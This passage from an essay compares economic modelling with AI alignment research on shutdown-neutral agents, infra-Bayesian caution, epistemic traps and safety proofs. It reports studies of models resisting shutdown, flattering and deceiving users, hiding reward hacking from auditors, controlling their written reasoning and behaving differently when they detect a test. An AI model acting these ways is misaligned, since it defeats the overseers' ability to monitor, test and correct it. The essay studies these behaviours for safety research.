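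| An agent nobody could build, such as AIXI | There is some reason to expect real systems to share its properties |

Kosoy wants safety arguments as near the top of the table as possible. She thinks models at the bottom are still useful for demonstrating threats and checking whether a theory is heading in the right direction, and as a backup plan. One person replied that it was unrealistic to expect anything from the top two rows. Kosoy would also ask how strong the evidence is for the formal result and how well theorists can justify its assumptions. She warns especially against assuming away the core of the problem, which is roughly what macroeconomists did when they built models in which everyone repays their debts.

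### Choosing the agent

Nobody designed the economy, so a macroeconomic model can never reach the top of Kosoy's table. Economists can sometimes write the rules of a market, though. In 1994 the American government began selling radio frequencies in auctions that economists had helped to design. But the economists had to take the bidders as they were, whereas AI developers can try to change a system that does not fit a theory.

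Elliott Thornley proposes to do this by training agents to violate the completeness axiom. His agent would have preferences between two outcomes only if it ran for the same length of time in both. A robot that collects coins would rather collect five in an hour than three, but would have no preference between five coins in one hour and ten coins in two. Adding a coin to either option would not create a preference, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg did not. Such a robot would have no reason to give up coins to stop someone from switching it off early.

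In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues tested the idea on small simulated agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. Agents earned more reward for collecting more of the coins they could reach in the time they had, and less if they kept choosing runs of the same length. They learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose more or less at random between short and long runs.

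An agent on a grid with a few coins is very different from a system that writes software for days, and later training might fill the gap in the agent's preferences. If Yudkowsky is right about what training on long tasks rewards, such training would tend to fill it. Still, economists cannot attempt anything similar, because they cannot retrain households to care less about the future, even if that might make their models easier to solve.

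Developers can also design a system so that a theory has to cover only part of it. Kosoy suggests that a component nobody understands could propose answers along with formal certificates that they are valid. She also suggests proving that, whatever that component does, the whole system will do no worse than if it had done nothing. Only the rest of the system would then have to match the theory closely.

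Because developers can design AI agents, evidence about how those agents behave is harder to interpret. A review by Smart and colleagues found that most papers on value alignment rely on utility maximization. They ask why anyone should be surprised that models behave according to utility theory when developers train them according to the axioms of rational choice. If a model's choices are consistent because it was trained on a single score, they are weak evidence for coherence arguments, which are supposed to apply to capable agents regardless of how they arose.

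This is a serious objection to using measured preferences as support for the theory. But the results of Ford and colleagues and of Zhou and Ackerman show that such training does not simply install a utility function. The objection also matters less to someone who only wants to predict how systems will choose, as long as they are trained in the same way.

Economics has a well-known example of a theory changing what it describes. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, gives a price for an option, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that option prices in Chicago at first differed considerably from the formula but came to match it closely, partly because traders were using it. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again, and the close match has not fully returned.

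### The Lucas critique applied to AI

The Lucas critique has a close parallel in AI, where the patterns that researchers measure may change when developers train systems differently.

Forecasts of AI capabilities already show the danger of relying on a measured trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people take to do them. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but that it doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models. If models can now do one-hour tasks, the old trend implies 11-hour tasks in two years, while the new one implies tasks of about 116 hours.

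Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and training models to reason before answering. The exception was an index based on unusual machine-learning problems, where models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the new training had not focused on such conditions. Several changes happened in the same few months, so nobody can be sure which mattered, but a change in training is a more likely explanation than chance.

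Safety measurements can shift too. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there. METR's *Notes* report an experiment from April 2026 in which researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the share of these instructions that the models followed roughly tripled, from 2.9% to 8.8% on average, though it remained low.

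A test can also stop working because the systems being tested learn to recognise it. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in the *Notes* that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like bait. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Banks that know how the Fed's stress test works pose a similar problem.

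Complete knowledge of how a system behaves in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two medical treatments. It has learned exactly how well each one works for its patients, and it always picks the one it expects to work best. Doctors then start also giving every patient a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only two in five had before. The table shows how often each treatment would succeed according to two sets of beliefs the AI might have.

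| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both sets of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, the other set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen. They agree about the patients who already had that blood pressure and disagree about the other three-fifths, whom nobody has observed in that condition. Someone who has watched the AI treat only the original patients therefore cannot know which treatment it will now choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in a new environment. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new conditions were common in the old environment. They assume that the AI chooses optimally given its beliefs. Real systems may not, which would make prediction even harder.

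Lucas's answer was to look for what stays fixed when policy changes. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* restates this idea for AI systems that learn to predict an economy. If a system has learned only the overall pattern under the old policy, its predictions under a new policy will be wrong by as much as the pattern shifts. This is a strong argument for preferring theory to extrapolation, provided the theory has found what stays fixed.

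Economists can't be sure that their models rest on features of behavior that stay fixed when policy changes. *Why bother with microfoundations* (2012), a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, doubts that even people's tastes are fixed, because economic policy may change how much they dislike risk. Smets and Wouters's estimates of how often firms change their prices also differed between periods of high and low inflation.

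Alignment theorists have a harder version of the problem. Economists can treat people's tastes as given while policy varies, but when developers change how they train an AI system, they may change what it pursues. Facts about the tasks are more likely to stay fixed. A robot cannot fetch the coffee after someone has switched it off, no matter how developers trained it. This part of the argument for instrumental convergence should survive any change in training. But training does affect whether the robot acts on that fact and whether it cares more about the coffee than about obeying the person at the switch.

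The limits on computation are also permanent in a sense, because every real system will have some. But theorists have no general account of how agents behave under such limits. In *We are confused about agency*, a post from February 2026, Wyeth argues that expected-utility maximization works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, but he doesn't expect a similarly clean theory of limited ones. He thinks researchers may need different models for different aspects of limited agents' behaviour. A critic replied that flaws in one theory usually mean a better one can be found. The critic added that a theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of unlimited ones as the limits disappear, much as Sommerfeld's model of hydrogen reduced to Bohr's for slow electrons.

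Wyeth replied that this describes what such a theory would be like but gives no evidence that one exists. Benjamin Moll had a similar problem when he looked for a replacement for rational expectations, because there are countless ways to be less than fully rational. If Wyeth is right, theorists will have to work out separately for each kind of system what stays fixed, and check again when developers change its training.

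## Which of the economists' practices can alignment theory use?

Central banks set interest rates without waiting for economists to agree on what stays fixed when policy changes. They test policies in several models, prepare for bad cases and publish forecasts as ranges. Alignment researchers have counterparts to most of these practices, but some are much more developed than others.

### Planning against a set of worlds

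An agent whose hypotheses exclude the truth can keep making the same mistake forever. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and estimates it from past flips. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the learner settles on 50%, which is a reasonable summary. But suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives about a two-in-three chance to the side that is about to stop coming up. More data never corrects this error, because no fixed bias fits these flips.

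Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to deal with such cases. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as "every second flip is tails", and leave the rest open. It therefore covers a whole set of environments, and the agent scores each policy by the worst of them:

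score of a policy = lowest expected reward in any environment in the set

The agent picks the policy with the highest score. Diffractor and Kosoy imagine an opponent called Murphy, who sees the policy and then chooses the environment.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and an agent knows only that between 30% and 60% are red. If the agent follows the rule in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), it would pay at most $30 for a bet that returns $100 on red, and at most $40 for the same bet on black. The small Qwen3 model's preference for a known 50% chance over an unknown one violated expected utility theory but fits this rule.

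Gelb's main example shows when such caution helps. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on the answer. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice doesn't depend on his guesses expects to gain 5 cents. But he has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega can pick one he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian allows for every way Omega might choose, sees that any bet could lose money on average, and refuses.

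One objection to planning for the worst case is that the worst case is nearly always a disaster, so an agent that planned for it would never cross a road. But an infra-Bayesian agent can weigh many hypotheses and learn which ones fit. One hypothesis might be that at most one crossing in a million ends badly. If the agent learns that this hypothesis fits, it assumes the worst only about what the hypothesis leaves open.

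Robust control starts from one complete model and cannot prepare for anything that the model rules out. An infra-Bayesian has the advantage of not needing a complete model. For example, a central bank in 2006 could have assumed that bank losses would stay below a tenth of annual output, whatever their source, without a theory of bank runs. But someone would still have to choose a limit tight enough to give a useful guarantee, and that limit might be false.

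### What caution costs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares a small infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. Each agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also had a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world. Regret in the table is how much less an agent could expect to earn than someone who knew the truth.

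| Actual worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian that expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |

Each choice of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to the agent's regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times. The agent worked out which machine gave the higher reward but avoided that machine because it might be trapped.

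The experiment is a limited test of the theory because neither agent faced the harder problem of a trap that nobody had described to it. Even the badly mistaken Bayesian gave risky worlds a 1% chance, so it had considered the truth but underestimated its probability. Robust control is designed for that kind of error.

Aryal and colleagues also tested an environment that responds to an agent's policy, the difficulty Lucas raised. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does, but other drivers may adapt to a self-driving car's general driving style. The test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing $1 as well. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below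 that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, whereas a central bank has to find out how people form their expectations.

Larger problems may need too much computation. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient learning method for a special case in which linear equations describe both the rewards and the agent's partial knowledge. The method's total shortfall from the best result the agent could have guaranteed grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient method. Kosoy and Pathak fairly call their result a small step.

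### A version of AIXI that admits ignorance

AIXI's predictions also have gaps, which occur when the programs it uses to predict stop producing output. Besides interpreting these gaps as the agent's death or as a defect, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating them as complete ignorance. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the agent faces a set of possibilities, as an infra-Bayesian does.

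To value a plan, they use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities add up to less than one. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of a reward of 10 and a 20% chance of a reward of 4, the other 50% is missing, and no reward can be below zero. The chance of getting at least 4 is 50%, and the chance of getting 10 is 30%. The integral therefore counts the first four units at 50% and the next six at 30%:

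4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8

This is also the ordinary average if the missing half always leads to zero. The two values match because, for AIXI's beliefs, the integral equals the lowest average over all the ways of filling in what is missing.

How cautiously a pessimistic agent behaves can depend on which rewards the theorist lists as possible, a detail that looks harmless. In their example, the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky one gives 2 but may silence the environment. If 1 and 2 are the only rewards listed, the worst that can follow silence is a reward of 1 forever, which is no worse than playing safe. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 and playing safe is worth 1, so the agent takes the risk. If the theorist adds a reward of 0 to the list, even though the environment never gives it, the risk is worth only 2/3 and the agent plays safe.

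The integral has the technical advantage that, in many cases, a computer could approach a plan's value from below, with estimates that only improve. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Their method also applies only where programs stop predicting. If every program makes confident but wrong predictions, no probability is missing, and the agent is as overconfident as ordinary AIXI.

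All of these methods, including robust control, can produce an agent that does nothing useful. If switching itself off is worth zero, and every job it might do has a worst case slightly below zero, a strict worst-case agent always switches itself off. Hansen and Sargent limit the pessimism by considering only alternative models that the available data could not easily rule out. Alignment theorists have no such data about systems far more capable than today's, so they have little basis for deciding how much pessimism is reasonable.

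### Learning with a wrong model

Economists also study what happens when people keep learning but cannot conceive of the truth. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an agent does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs, though possibly false, fit the resulting data as well as any it can hold. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems.

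In one of their models, an assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct him. Suppose people approve of 60% of the agreeable answers and 80% of the honest ones. The assistant assumes that these two rates always add up to 100%, so if agreement wins approval 60% of the time, it infers that honesty would win it 40% of the time. An assistant that always agrees therefore has reason to continue, and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. One that starts out honest sees 80% approval and stays honest.

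| Approval of agreeing | Approval of honesty | Assistant with a correct model | Assistant with the one-dial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | Honest | Honest |
| 60% | 80% | Honest | Agreeable or honest, depending on how it starts |
| 20% | 40% | Honest | Keeps switching |
| 60% | 40% | Agreeable | Agreeable |

In the third row, whichever kind of answer the assistant tries does badly, which makes the other kind look good. So rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough to make this assistant reliably honest. People also have to reject agreeable answers more than half the time.

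The second row has a simple remedy that follows from the model's equations. The assistant drifts towards agreement only if it already agrees more than three-quarters of the time. If developers made it give honest answers 30% of the time, whatever it believed, it would get enough evidence to change its belief.

That remedy fails if no evidence can move the agent far enough. In a second model, honesty is worth 10, successful deception 100 and getting caught −100, so deception has the higher expected value only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can never put that chance above 10% keeps deceiving however often people catch it, much as the robot that gave the bad case no chance ignored every warning, while an agent that can never put it below 90% never deceives. An agent whose estimate can fall on either side of 45% may stay honest, but only because it never tests how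 risky deception is.

Xu and colleagues tested both models on language models from six families, including small versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Each system played 50 rounds and could see the ten most recent results. In the first test, the systems were mostly honest when people rewarded honesty but not agreement. They got stuck in different habits when people rewarded both, and switched most often when people rewarded neither. In the second test, systems with overconfident beliefs deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, while those with pessimistic beliefs almost never did.

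The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. In the first test, a system that repeats whatever was just approved and switches after disapproval would produce the same pattern without any one-dial model. In the second test, the researchers put the beliefs in the systems' instructions, so a system that ignores its failures after being told that the risk is tiny may simply be following its instructions.

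Xu and colleagues describe flattery and deception as structural necessities, but their theorems show this only for systems with the beliefs they assume. Like Schelling's checkerboard model, the theorems show how an outcome could arise, in this case how a system could keep behaving badly while learning sensibly from its data. To use them as a diagnosis, researchers would need to find out which beliefs a trained network can form, and nobody has a general method for that.

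### Ranges instead of predictions

When economists cannot defend a single forecast, they can give a range. Bellot and colleagues do this for their medical AI, whose new patients all take a second drug. Among the two-fifths of the original patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, treatment 2 always worked and treatment 1 worked half the time, which puts treatment 2 ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. The AI might believe anything about the other three-fifths, and that could move the gap by up to 60 points either way:

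advantage of treatment 2 = 20 ± 60 points

So the AI may expect treatment 2 to do anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better than treatment 1, and an observer cannot rule out either choice. If four-fifths of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the range would be from 20 to 60 points better. The AI would then expect treatment 2 to do better whatever it believed about the other patients, so the observer could be sure it would not choose treatment 1.

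Bellot and colleagues also calculate how the range widens when their assumptions are weakened. Few of the results about idealized agents allow such a calculation. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients can be slightly wrong, the range grows from between −40 and 80 to between −55 and 88. It also grows if the AI is pursuing its own measure of health, which usually but not always agrees with the doctors' measure. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range.

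Some things about an AI cannot be learned by observing it, however long the observation lasts. If the AI learns that conditions have changed but not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out anything it might do. An observer also cannot establish whether the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness.

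Like the Bank of England's recent scenarios, and unlike its old fan charts, these ranges come without probabilities. They are most useful when a system chooses among a few options and someone has measured the results of each. An assistant that writes software and sends emails has no such list of options, and its developers could not supply the values the formula needs.

### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

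Regulators who stress-test banks have to take the banks as they are, but alignment researchers can deliberately train a model to have a particular flaw, then test whether a group of investigators can find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to give the answers it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even if users would not want them. The model learned about some fifty supposed quirks of these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and further training taught it not to admit what it was doing. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

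Four teams are too few to measure how reliable any method is, but the difference in their access suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model may miss a flaw that insiders could find. A bank examiner would likewise miss a lot without seeing the bank's books.

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. The researchers had to plant it through training, so the training data contained documents about it that the teams could search. The experiment also covers only a flaw that somebody thought of, just as the Fed's 2022 scenario covered only a recession with low interest rates. If training produces a flaw that nobody planned, there may be no documents about it, and nobody knows what to search for.

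Bank stress tests also have consequences that this experiment lacked, since a bank that falls short has to raise capital. A developer could decide in advance what to do if its auditors miss a planted flaw, for instance delay a release until they can find flaws of that kind.

### Stating where a proof applies

Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, would require something like the warning labels that David Colander wanted on economic models. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system will meet the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

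Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. Engineers might prove that it will never push a patient's blood sugar below a dangerous level if the sensor is accurate to within 10% and the patient absorbs insulin at a normal rate. Because these conditions are explicit, the engineers can monitor them. For example, they could fit a second sensor and have the pump switch to a fixed dose whenever the two disagree. The economic models of 2006 also relied on a condition, that everyone repays their debts, but their users got no warning when people stopped repaying.

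The pump is a favourable case because it affects one patient in a few measurable ways. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about the physical world are mostly unattainable, since nobody has accurate enough models or enough data about the starting conditions. For a general assistant, the world model would have to cover how people react to what it tells them. Faster methods of proof would not help, because the difficulty is in getting accurate premises. Supporters have pursued the idea anyway, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on it.

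Xu and colleagues raise two further objections. A policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model leaves out the truth. And a proof about a fixed policy does not cover a system that keeps learning, because the system may later settle into bad behaviour. They propose that developers call a system safe only if every behaviour it could settle into is safe.

The second objection is a good one for any system that learns after release. The first also applies to their own definition. To work out which behaviours an agent could settle into, a developer has to know how the environment really responds to each action and what the agent can believe about it. Someone would have to describe the environment, and that description could be wrong in the same ways as Dalrymple's world model.

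One partial answer is to make the world model a set of possibilities, as infra-Bayesians do, and to prove that the system is safe in all of them. The proof then holds as long as one of those possibilities is true. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for examples in which a single probability distribution is not enough. But as the set grows, engineers can prove less about what the system will do, and the easiest system to certify is again one that does nothing.

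Developers also have to decide what happens when a condition fails. The pump can fall back on a fixed dose while someone calls a nurse. But a system halfway through rewriting a company's payment software may have no safe state to return to, and stopping at once could do more damage than carrying on.
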